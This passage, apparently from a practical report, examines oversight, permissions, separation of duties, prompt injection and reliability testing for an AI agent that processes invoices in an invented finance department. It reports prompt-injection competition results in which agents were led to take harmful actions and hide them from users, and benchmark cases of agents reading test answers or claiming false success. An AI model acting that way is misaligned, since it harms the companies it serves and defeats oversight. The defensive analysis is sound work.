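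If a better screen added 17 seconds of reading to each of the 1,500 exceptions, as in the volunteers' test, the extra time would cost the department about $420 a month. Reviewers might also reject more correct invoices. At the test's rate, they would reject 78 more, which would cost another $780 to sort out at $10 each. Each percentage point added to the catch rate saves $630, so the change would save more than it costs if reviewers caught two more errors in every hundred.

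### Fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how extra approval requests can make review less safe. In the model, each routine request uses up some of the attention a reviewer will need for a later, dangerous one. Beyond a certain point, more requests therefore lead to more bad actions being approved, and the safest number is lower than asking about every action. This result comes from applying an assumption that people tire to real scored actions, not from observing reviewers.

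The evidence is mixed on whether the number of requests affects how well people review them. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated. In Yan's experiment, the model's screening cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 but didn't make people stricter about the bad ones. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short to tire anyone.

The department can safely drop approval requests that ordinary code can decide, such as whether an invoice matches its order and receipt. A check by another model is less reliable. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers mostly approved, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic writes that the check does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

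### Planted errors, rotation and incentives

The remaining remedies are mostly proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the agent's results. If a reviewer misses them, they suggest a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's test shows that a planted error can measure attention, but not that people become more careful when they know some errors are planted.

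The invented department could add 20 false invoices a month to the exceptions, with the same kinds of fault as its real ones. The approval program would have to identify them and block payment even if a reviewer approved them. If the reviewers caught 12 of the 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so a single month would reveal only a very large drop in it. After five months and 100 false invoices, the margin of error would shrink to about ten percentage points either way. The reviews themselves would cost $40 a month.

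A drop in the time spent on each invoice is another possible warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well on the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that the system times her reviews can leave an invoice open without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both recommend rotating reviewers, but neither group tested it. If attention falls with the number of similar requests, changing tasks should help, but a new reviewer also knows less about the suppliers. As a compromise, two experienced clerks could alternate between reviewing the agent's work and processing invoices by hand, which would also maintain the skills they need to spot mistakes. In the invented department, this would divide the 71 daily exceptions into two sittings of about 36. Yu and colleagues also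 suggest that someone recheck the work when one person has approved a long unbroken run of requests, but they didn't test this either.

To counter automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A clerk would enter the quantity from the goods receipt and only then see the agent's figure. They base this recommendation on earlier experiments with other AI systems, and mention early evidence that people dislike tools designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Recording a judgement first also takes longer, so the department might reserve it for large payments.

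Finally, the reviewer should not benefit from approving. Mitchell and colleagues base this recommendation on research into workplace roles and do not report testing it with agents. A manager whose bonus depends on paying invoices on time has a reason to check them less carefully on the last day of the month. Paying reviewers for each rejection would instead give them a reason to hold up correct invoices. The department could judge reviewers by whether they catch planted errors and approve correct invoices, not by how many invoices they process.

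## Permissions, separation of duties and hostile documents

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and most of the invented department's ordinary invoices never reach a reviewer. The damage from those errors depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read orders and draft postings does little harm even if someone deceives it completely, while one with a finance manager's login could empty the company's bank account.

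### An identity of its own

The quickest way to connect an agent to the accounting system is to give it an employee's user name and password. Suppose the invented department lends it the login of Maria, a clerk. The log shows that Maria posted 476 invoices on Tuesday, and nobody can tell which ones the agent posted. If $9,000 goes to the wrong account, Maria can't prove that she didn't send it. The agent also gets all her access rights, including ones it never needs, and the department can't block the agent without blocking her too.

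A borrowed login can also defeat approval rules. Software often compares user names to stop people from approving their own invoices. If the agent enters an invoice under Maria's name and approves it under the finance manager's, the names differ and the invoice goes through.

The agent therefore needs an account of its own. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST, the US standards institute, to help access systems tell agents from people and link each agent to the users it works for. Most of the technology already exists. OAuth issues passes that grant limited access, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across several systems. The proposal is only a draft for discussion. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

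*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that an agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of a user. An agent that matches invoices overnight needs its own identity because no user is present. But if a manager asks an HR agent about a colleague's salary, the agent may have access to files that the manager isn't allowed to see. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who receive its output. When an agent acts for a user, the log should record both.

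An agent with its own identity can still leave a misleading log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's rights. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Each entry should therefore also include the document, tool and approval behind the action, and the agent should not be able to edit the log.

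### The least access for each invoice

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its job requires. Companies rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The paper also notes that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task needs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates five levels at which a company can limit access. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

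- **Tools:** The agent has tools for orders, receipts and invoices, but none for payroll.
- **Calls:** It can post an invoice only after the match has succeeded.
- **Values:** It can write only to the e-mail address in the supplier's record, and post no more than the invoice amount.
- **Data:** It receives the last four digits of a bank account instead of the full number.
- **Delegation:** If it starts a second agent to read a PDF, that agent gets no access to the ledger.

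Credentials, the keys or tokens that prove who is making a request, should also expire quickly. For the monitor invoice, the agent could receive a token that expires after 15 minutes and lets it read one order and its receipts and post one invoice of up to $9,000. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. Software can reset an agent's access that often and issue only the credentials each task needs, which leaves fewer to misuse.

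The software must not let a hostile document determine how much access the agent gets. *Authorization Architectures* warns that a manipulated request could lead to broader permissions than intended. Code should therefore set permissions from the job type and record number, never from the text of an e-mail.

Exceptions make this harder, because nobody knows in advance which records the agent will need. A reasonable compromise is to let it read widely within purchasing but limit what it can change. If it needs more access, it should request a new token, and a fixed rule or a person should decide whether to grant it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for explicit permission before an agent goes beyond its current task.

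The language model never needs a password or key. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform, gives each agent its own digital certificate when the agent starts and places other secrets only in the isolated programs that run the tools. So a manipulated model can't reveal a secret, although it can still call a tool that uses one.

### Spending limits and revocation

An agent that can make payments should have a spending limit. PYMNTS lists transaction caps and instant revocation among the safeguards that finance chiefs need for agents. The program that holds the bank login should enforce the caps, so that nothing the agent writes can override them.

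A cap on each payment doesn't stop a series of smaller ones, and a cap on the daily total may be too loose to help. Suppose the invented department's ordinary invoices average $1,000. It pays about 405 of them a day, so the daily cap must be above $405,000, perhaps $500,000, which would leave room for $95,000 in false payments on a normal day. A cap for each supplier is much tighter. If a cleaning firm has never billed more than $3,000 a month, the program can hold any payment that would take the firm's monthly total above $4,000.

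The program also has to reserve money before it pays. If $10,000 remains under a cap and two $9,000 payments arrive at the same time, the program could approve both unless it reserves the first amount before checking the second.

Revocation means withdrawing the agent's access before its credentials expire. At 476 invoices in an eight-hour day, the agent handles about one a minute, so it could process another 15 if the department had to wait for a 15-minute token to expire. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking identity and permission centrally at every request, and keeping a register of approved agents that denies access to any agent or key not on it. With these controls, removing the invoice agent from the register would stop its next call, but not payments already in the queue. The stop command should also hold queued payments and cut off any agents the invoice agent has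 started.

### Who may do what in the invoice process

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. It comes from accounting and is much older than computers. In the invented department, the division could look like this:

| Task | What the agent may do | Who carries it out | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a vendor | Draft the record | Supplier-records clerk | Head of accounts payable |
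| Change bank details | Pass on the request | Supplier-records clerk, after phoning the supplier | Head of accounts payable |
| Approve an invoice | Prepare the posting and evidence | Fixed rules in code for ordinary invoices; the finance manager for exceptions and large amounts | None beyond the approver, who can't have entered the invoice |
| Release payment | Check whether it has gone out | Payment program | A valid approval for that amount and account |

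The agent prepares work at every stage but completes none of these four tasks. Some combinations of rights are dangerous enough that it should never hold them, even temporarily:

| Rights held together | What a deceived agent could do |
|---|---|
| Create a vendor and approve its invoices | Set up a false company and approve its bill |
| Change bank details and approve invoices | Redirect a genuine supplier's money, then approve the bill |
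| Change bank details and release payments | Send money for an approved invoice to a stranger |
| Enter and approve the same invoice | Approve its own misreading of the quantity |
| Approve an invoice and release its payment | Pay without anyone else's consent |
| Any of these tasks and control of its own permissions or log | Remove its limits and hide the result |

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the ban, like an approval gate, has to cover every route to the same result, including other tools. An agent with no "change bank details" button might still be able to upload a spreadsheet of supplier records that overwrites the account numbers. The department should also add up the rights the agent gains from different users. If it works for the records clerk in the morning and the finance manager in the afternoon, it could hold a forbidden combination of rights by the end of the day.

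The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Drafting an invoice posting might qualify, but moving money almost certainly would not.

### False bank details and prompt injection

Criminals were diverting supplier payments long before companies had AI agents. Typically, someone poses as a supplier by e-mail, announces a new bank account and waits for the next payment. The FBI counts this as business email compromise, along with other e-mail frauds. The category cost victims $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud, according to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3. Most of the money left by wire transfer, CyberScoop reports. In 2024, the centre received 21,442 complaints with losses of nearly $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). That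 is about $130,000 per complaint.

An agent adds a new weakness because its language model receives both instructions and documents as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In prompt injection, someone puts text in an invoice, e-mail or web page, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. The clerk who started the agent may never see the text.

The old fraud of sending false bank details also works on an agent without prompt injection. The message "Our bank details have changed" contains no command, and a real supplier might send the same sentence, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions wouldn't catch it. A clerk who calls the supplier to confirm the change can stop the fraud with or without prompt injection, provided the agent can't update the details on its own.

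### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to deceive agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final message to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents that used tools such as e-mail and finance software, and 2.5% for coding agents.

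The attackers knew the conversation and the exact action they had to make the agent take, which a criminal writing to an accounts department usually wouldn't know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. But a fraudster could read the agent's reply and write again, which the attackers in the study couldn't do.

Organisers have repeated the competition through August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended payments, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do better on a related benchmark from the same security firm, Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from July:

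| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

The figures come from Anthropic, which makes the two models with the best results in the table. The right-hand column matters more for an accounts department, because a criminal can send 15 invoices as easily as one.

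Attack success also depends heavily on the environment the agent works in. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. Safeguards helped more in Anthropic's own tests of a browser agent, where they cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but the tests can't rule out an attack that nobody tried. Schneier doubts that anyone can prevent prompt injection completely, as does OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

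### Whether two agents count as two people

A department might have one agent prepare each payment and another approve it. Giving them separate credentials limits access, since someone who takes over the first agent can't use its rights to approve anything. But if both run on the same model, the second is a weak check on the first, because text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of deceiving each of two agents. It would deceive both once in 40,000 attempts if their mistakes were independent, but once in 400 if half of the attacks that deceived the first agent also deceived the second. The real rate could be lower than one in 400, because an approving agent usually receives different text from the agent that reads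 the invoice.

Running the approving agent on a different model helps only to a degree, because attacks that beat one model can also work on another. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. But none of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The approving agent should therefore run on the model that resists attacks better. It should also work from the order, receipt and supplier record, and never from the first agent's summary.

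*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes another objection, that people can't approve their own requests but agents can by passing them through each other. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts approval by several agents for moderate risks but adds a person when the stakes are high. For the invoice process, two agents running on the same model should count as one party, and the second approval should come from a person or fixed rules in code.

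### Filtering text or limiting the agent

One defence is a detector that scans each document for suspicious passages. The harness can also mark where outside text begins and repeat the user's request after it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compared several such defences. Without an attack, marking outside text or repeating the request raised the amount of completed work by 10–13% for two models and lowered it by 3–7% for a third. Under severe attack, agents completed 10–30% less work whether they had one of these defences, a detector or no defence. In some tests, the detector let more than 5% of attacks through.

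Other defences limit what a deceived agent can do. A tool filter, for example, leaves the agent only the tools its task seems to need. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that such a filter reduced the attack success rate to 5.6% with GPT-4o and 7.0% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, both old models. With Qwen3-Max, the filter stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86% to 6% because it removed tools the agent needed for later steps. Jing's design, which separates planning, approval, execution and auditing, cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

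Jing tested computer commands, not invoices, but a similar refusal rate in the invented department would hold up about 940 ordinary invoices a month. Processing them by hand at $10 each would cost $9,400.

A company can also keep hostile text away from the agent's tools. *Tool Result Parsing* proposes having a model extract only the data the task needs and discard the rest, though this extra step causes some mistakes when there is no attack. For an invoice, a model without any tools could read the PDF and return the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount in fixed formats. Code would reject anything else, so a sentence hidden in the PDF would never reach the agent that can post invoices. A false amount would still pass these checks, but matching the invoice against the order and receipt should catch it. Supplier e-mails about exceptions are harder because the agent has to read them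 in full, so while it works on these cases it should be able to draft changes but not make them.

Removing a permission costs least when the agent rarely needs it. Suppose 30 of the invented department's suppliers change their bank details each month, and a clerk spends 15 minutes checking and entering each change. If the clerk's time costs $1 a minute, giving this task to the clerk instead of the agent costs $450 a month. Preventing one diverted payment of $9,000 would cover that cost for 20 months.

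## Testing the agent before it gets authority

Narrow permissions limit the damage a bad agent can do, but the department still has to find out how often its agent makes mistakes before letting it post anything. Vendors and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) usually report an average success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes when it tries each one once, but two agents with the same average can behave very differently.

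### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two agents each process the same 100 invoices eight times, and both average 80% accuracy. Agent A gets the same 80 invoices right every time and the same 20 wrong, while Agent B has an 80% chance of getting any invoice right on any attempt.

Agents A and B differ in pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate runs. Agent A's pass^8 is 0.80, while Agent B's is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17.

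To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task at least k times and counts the successes. The task's score is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs, and pass^k is the average score over all tasks. Suppose an agent gets an invoice right in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of those ways include only successes, so for k = 3 the invoice scores 0.4.

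A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k runs, so agents look better the more often they try. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports both measures for a GPT-5 agent that operates ordinary desktop programs. In ten runs, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It solved the other 42% or so in some runs but not others, so a single test run of those tasks could have gone either way.

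If a finance department processes each invoice only once, agents A and B will both get 20 in 100 wrong, but they need different remedies. If agent A's 20 failures are all credit notes, the department can send credit notes to a clerk and trust the agent with the rest. No such rule works for agent B, whose errors can occur on any invoice. The department can instead have agent B prepare each posting three times and use the answer that at least two runs agree on. If its errors are independent, this raises its success rate to about 90%, but the extra runs would not help agent A.

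### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues built their study of 15 models around such differences. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and caused tool faults. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is best:

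| Dimension | Measure | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Similar mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Similar order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 |
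| | Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score, reversed | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The first measure is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, one with four scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so a consistency score needs an accuracy figure beside it. The least accurate agent, which completed 16.7% of its tasks, scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one that completed about half scored 0.55.

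Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The models differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users, than in how well they handled tool faults. Sensitivity to wording would be a problem in accounts payable, where every supplier writes its e-mails differently.

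The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. In customer service, the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, a mistake finance departments fear. The scores also depend on how well GPT-4o, an old model, judged the violations.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy over two years of model releases. The evidence that reliability lags is convincing, especially for consistency, but part of the gap comes from how reliability is scored. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.69 for overall reliability and the best agent scores 0.87, so reliability has much less room to rise. Some measures, such as robustness to tool faults, are already close to their maximum.

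Reliability also improved unevenly across kinds of work, moderately in customer service and barely in research tasks. Princeton University's *Agent*, a page of results for GPT-5.5, lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one of two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other. A department therefore can't assume that an agent reliable at one job will be reliable at another.

Higher accuracy could eventually make inconsistency unimportant, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, put the accuracy needed for unattended, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. The right level for a particular department depends on how serious an error would be.

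### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

To look for causes of inconsistency, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness with which a language model chooses its words. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three models still failed some tasks they had solved in another run. Setting a model's randomness to zero, as developers often do, therefore does not guarantee repeatable results.

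Unclear instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Kimi 2.5's rose only from 35.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better in one attempt with clear instructions than with up to five retries in which they were told only that they had failed.

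The researchers took the clearer wording from the program that graded the tasks. An ordinary user couldn't do that, but a finance department is better placed because it writes both the procedure and the test. If its agent handles the same invoice differently from run to run, the department should first check whether the procedure can be read in two ways.

Cosmetic changes to the screen also lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. An agent that works through a graphical interface may therefore do better in a test on last year's version of the accounting software than it will on the current version.

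### Faults that actually reach the agent

Rabanser and colleagues report that most models cope well with tool faults. This seems to contradict the high rates of fabricated and unnoticed errors in the studies by Kaynar and Kraishan, but the results probably differ because the tests were not equally hard. In the procedure Rabanser and colleagues published, software causes a fault in 20% of tool calls, then retries each of them up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for 10.5% of these calls, so only about 2% of all calls reach the agent as failures.

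*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) used a harsher mix of faults: timeouts, dropped connections, request limits, incomplete and empty results, renamed fields and out-of-date data. In the medium setting, 15% to 20% of tool calls failed. The test also reworded each task, for example by reordering its conditions, adding irrelevant details or including a correction halfway through. It then compared the final records, because differently worded requests for the same meeting should produce the same calendar entry.

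With clear instructions and working tools, agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs. Rewording the tasks lowered this to 88.1%, and adding faults as well lowered it to 84%. A plain ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while an agent that also wrote reflections on its own failures recovered from 35 of 52.

The design is more useful than the results, which come from only 20 tasks, run twice each, on two models that are now old. Gupta calls request limits the most damaging fault, but agents passed 75 of 80 runs with that fault, only slightly fewer than the 77 of 80 they passed with a mixture of faults. Gupta also advises expecting 70–80% in daily use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but this is a rule of thumb, and a department should measure the drop itself.

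### Scores on tests close to office work

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), one of the most recent tests of this kind, comes from the software company Salesforce and gave 16 systems 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including payments, sales, customer support and IT service. Each task has its own list of checks, and the agent has to pass every one. The checks can cover the agent's actions and their order, its reply, the final records and the records it should have left alone.

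In one run, the agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was fine, and it had used the right tools in the right order. Only the check on the final records revealed the mistake, by showing a loyalty balance of 310 points instead of 155. Grading only the reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems in this comparison.

Success rates in the main run ranged from 64.3% for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B to 83.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The top eight systems were within three percentage points of each other, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 451 tasks, or 81.3%. These differences are too small to justify choosing one model over another, particularly since systems with similar scores changed places when the researchers repeated the test. Every system did worse in customer support than it did overall.

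Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds, with a pass^3 of 78.2%. With the same chance of success on every task, like agent B, it would have had a pass^3 of only about 63%. Its failures therefore fall largely on the same tasks, as agent A's do, so a department that identifies those tasks can keep them for its staff.

Avoiding forbidden actions is also easier than finishing the job. When a task ruled out certain actions or changes, the systems respected the ban in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. On tasks without a ban, they succeeded in 82.1%. An agent that refuses every task would never break a ban, so a test has to measure both whether the agent respects the ban and whether it completes the task.

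*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded the result and the procedure separately. Seven models handled 120 customer requests in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. In one example, two agents file the same bank dispute and leave identical final records. The rules for that case require the agent to tell the customer that the bank also needs a written confirmation and where to send it, but only one agent does so.

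The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but they reached it while following the required procedure in only 13.8% of runs. Four out of five correct results therefore involved a breach of procedure. Software already prevented the agents from submitting anything before the customer had confirmed it, so the breaches presumably involved mostly other requirements, such as notices and limits on what an agent may promise.

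The 13.8% figure is probably too pessimistic as a measure of serious violations, because a single fault of any severity failed the whole run. A language model judged the parts of the procedure that depend on wording, and software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had translated the regulations into checks. Tests of an agent for a regulated process should still record the steps as well as the result, as the procedure tests by Schabert and Peters also suggest.

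| Test | Latest result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench, October 2026 | 64.3–83.6% of tasks completed | Real customers and records; the main ranking uses one run per task |
| CXBench, 2026 | 69.3% right result, 13.8% with the right procedure | Real customers; findings by lawyers on whether a run broke the law |
| τ-bench, the 26 checked airline tasks, models to mid-2026 | Moderate gains in reliability | Office work other than airline customer service; 24 of the original 50 tasks had errors |

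None of these tests includes a particular company's suppliers, approval limits or old software. They can help a department shortlist models, but the department needs its own test to decide whether an agent may post invoices.

### Building the department's own test

The exception catalogue is a natural source of test cases. The invented department could choose 400 past exceptions, with several of every type, and 100 ordinary invoices at random. Each case needs the documents and records as they were on the day the invoice arrived. If the database already shows the credit note that settled the dispute a week later, the agent can copy the answer.

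A test weighted like this finds faults quickly but gives a misleading overall score. At the assumed error rates, the agent would mishandle about 42 exceptions and perhaps one ordinary invoice, an error rate of more than 8% on the test. To estimate the rate in daily work, the department has to weight each group's error rate by its share of that work: 15% × 10.5% + 85% × 0.5% = 2%.

Someone also has to check the test's answer key. In τ-bench, nearly half of the 50 airline tasks had faults such as wrong answers or unclear descriptions. Removing those tasks made most agents look better calibrated, because correct, confident answers were no longer marked wrong. Two people should therefore independently decide the right answer for each exception, and any disagreement should go to the owner of the rule. Banerjee and colleagues also confirmed for every task that a reference solution could reach the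 required records from a fresh start, which catches tasks that no agent could complete.

The agent must have no way to look up the test answers. According to Princeton University's tracker, the correct answers to the GAIA benchmark were in a folder that the agents could open, and some agents went straight to copies of the benchmark on the internet. The same check found that missing software also made the test unfairly hard, causing every task with an Excel file to fail. A finance department could make both mistakes by giving its agent a shared drive with last year's resolved cases but no working spreadsheet reader.

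Finally, the department should set aside about a third of the cases and not look at them while it adjusts the procedure. Otherwise it may write instructions that work only for the invoices it has already seen.

### Running the test

The agent should process each exception about five times, in a copy of the accounting system that starts from the same state every time. Running 400 cases five times costs $380 at the 19 cents per case that Schulz and colleagues measured for their agent. The department can then sort the cases into those the agent always gets right, those it always gets wrong and those that vary. Cases it always gets wrong suggest a missing rule or tool. If the results vary, the department should first check for an ambiguous instruction. A few of the runs should use reworded supplier e-mails, and some documents should contain false bank details or hidden instructions.

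Next come the injected faults. They have to reach the agent after any automatic retries, or the department will be testing its retry software instead. For invoices, the most useful ones might be these:

| Fault | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A search for earlier invoices returns 100 of 240 without an error | Fetch the rest, or report that the duplicate check is incomplete |
| The posting succeeds but the reply gets lost | Find the posting and not repeat it |
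| The accounting system refuses further requests for a minute | Wait and try again |
| An update renames the tax-code field | Use the new name, or stop and report it |
| A clerk puts the invoice on hold after the agent has read it | Leave the hold in place |

For each fault, the department should separately count correct results, failures the agent reports, and false claims of success. Handing a case to a clerk costs about $10, while a false claim costs an average of $400.

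To grade a run, ordinary code should compare the records with the expected result and ignore the agent's own summary. Take the invoice for 50 monitors when the warehouse received 48 and no second receipt exists. A correct run meets all of these conditions:

- The invoice is on hold with code QTY, and the ledger contains no posting for it.
- There is exactly one draft message to the supplier, and it gives the difference as $360.
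- No other invoice, order or supplier record has changed.
- The log shows that the agent searched for a second receipt before it placed the hold.
- The agent's report matches the records, so it doesn't claim to have sent the draft.

A program can check the first four conditions, while a person or a second model may have to judge the last. Testers can easily forget the third because they tend to look only at the record the agent was supposed to change.

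If the department changes the procedure or the model, it should run the old and new versions on the same cases and count how many become reliable or unreliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test for this comparison. If b cases become reliable and c cases become unreliable, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance. If a new version fixes 12 exceptions and breaks four, the statistic is (12 − 4)² / (12 + 4) = 4, so the improvement is probably real. The four broken cases still need attention, since one of them may be a duplicate payment.

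### How many invoices are enough

The invented department wants to stop reviewing ordinary invoices, which makes sense if the agent gets fewer than 0.83% of them wrong. It might test the agent on a random sample of invoices and accept it if it makes no errors. An agent with an error rate of 0.83% gets n invoices in a row right with probability (1 − 0.0083)ⁿ. That probability falls below 5% at about 360 invoices, so 360 invoices without an error give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.83%.

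The trouble is that a good agent will usually fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, the chance of 360 correct invoices in a row is 0.995³⁶⁰, or about 16%. The department would reject a suitable agent five times out of six. A better test uses more invoices and allows some errors:

| Invoices | Errors allowed | Agent at 0.83% passes | Agent at 0.5% passes | Agent at 0.25% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
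| 360 | 0 | 5% | 16% | 41% |
| 1,270 | 5 | 5% | 39% | 90% |
| 3,800 | 22 | 5% | 79% | Almost always |

The test needs 3,800 invoices because error rates of 0.5% and 0.83% are hard to tell apart in a much smaller sample. An agent with the lower rate would make about 19 errors on average and one with the higher rate about 32, which is enough of a difference to distinguish them most of the time. The test needs fewer exceptions. If the agent gets 42 of 400 wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7.5% and 13.5%, and even 7.5% is far above the rate at which review pays for itself.

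The error rate for a single type of exception is much less certain. An agent that handles forty cases in a row correctly could still have an error rate of 7%, so a clean record on one type is weak evidence that the agent can handle it alone.

The calculation also assumes that the invoices are all different and were chosen at random from the department's work. Running 72 invoices five times gives 360 results from only 72 different invoices. If the agent always misreads one supplier's layout, the extra runs won't reveal it unless that supplier is in the sample. The department also can't keep repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent with a 0.83% error rate has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh invoices. The department should fix the sample size and the number of allowed errors before it starts, and require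 a larger sample after a failure.

### A trial alongside staff

A separate test on 3,800 ordinary invoices would cost $38,000 if a clerk needs ten minutes to establish each right answer. If the test showed that the agent's true error rate was 1% instead of 0.5%, reviewing the 8,500 ordinary invoices would gain only $3,400 a month, so the test would take 11 months to pay for itself.

Running a trial in which the agent works alongside the clerks is much cheaper. The clerks process the invoices as usual, and the agent prepares its own version of each posting but cannot change the live records. The department gets 405 ordinary invoices a day, so it would have 3,800 in less than two working weeks, but the trial should last at least a month to include the rush before the books close. That month will also include about 1,500 new exceptions that nobody chose in advance.

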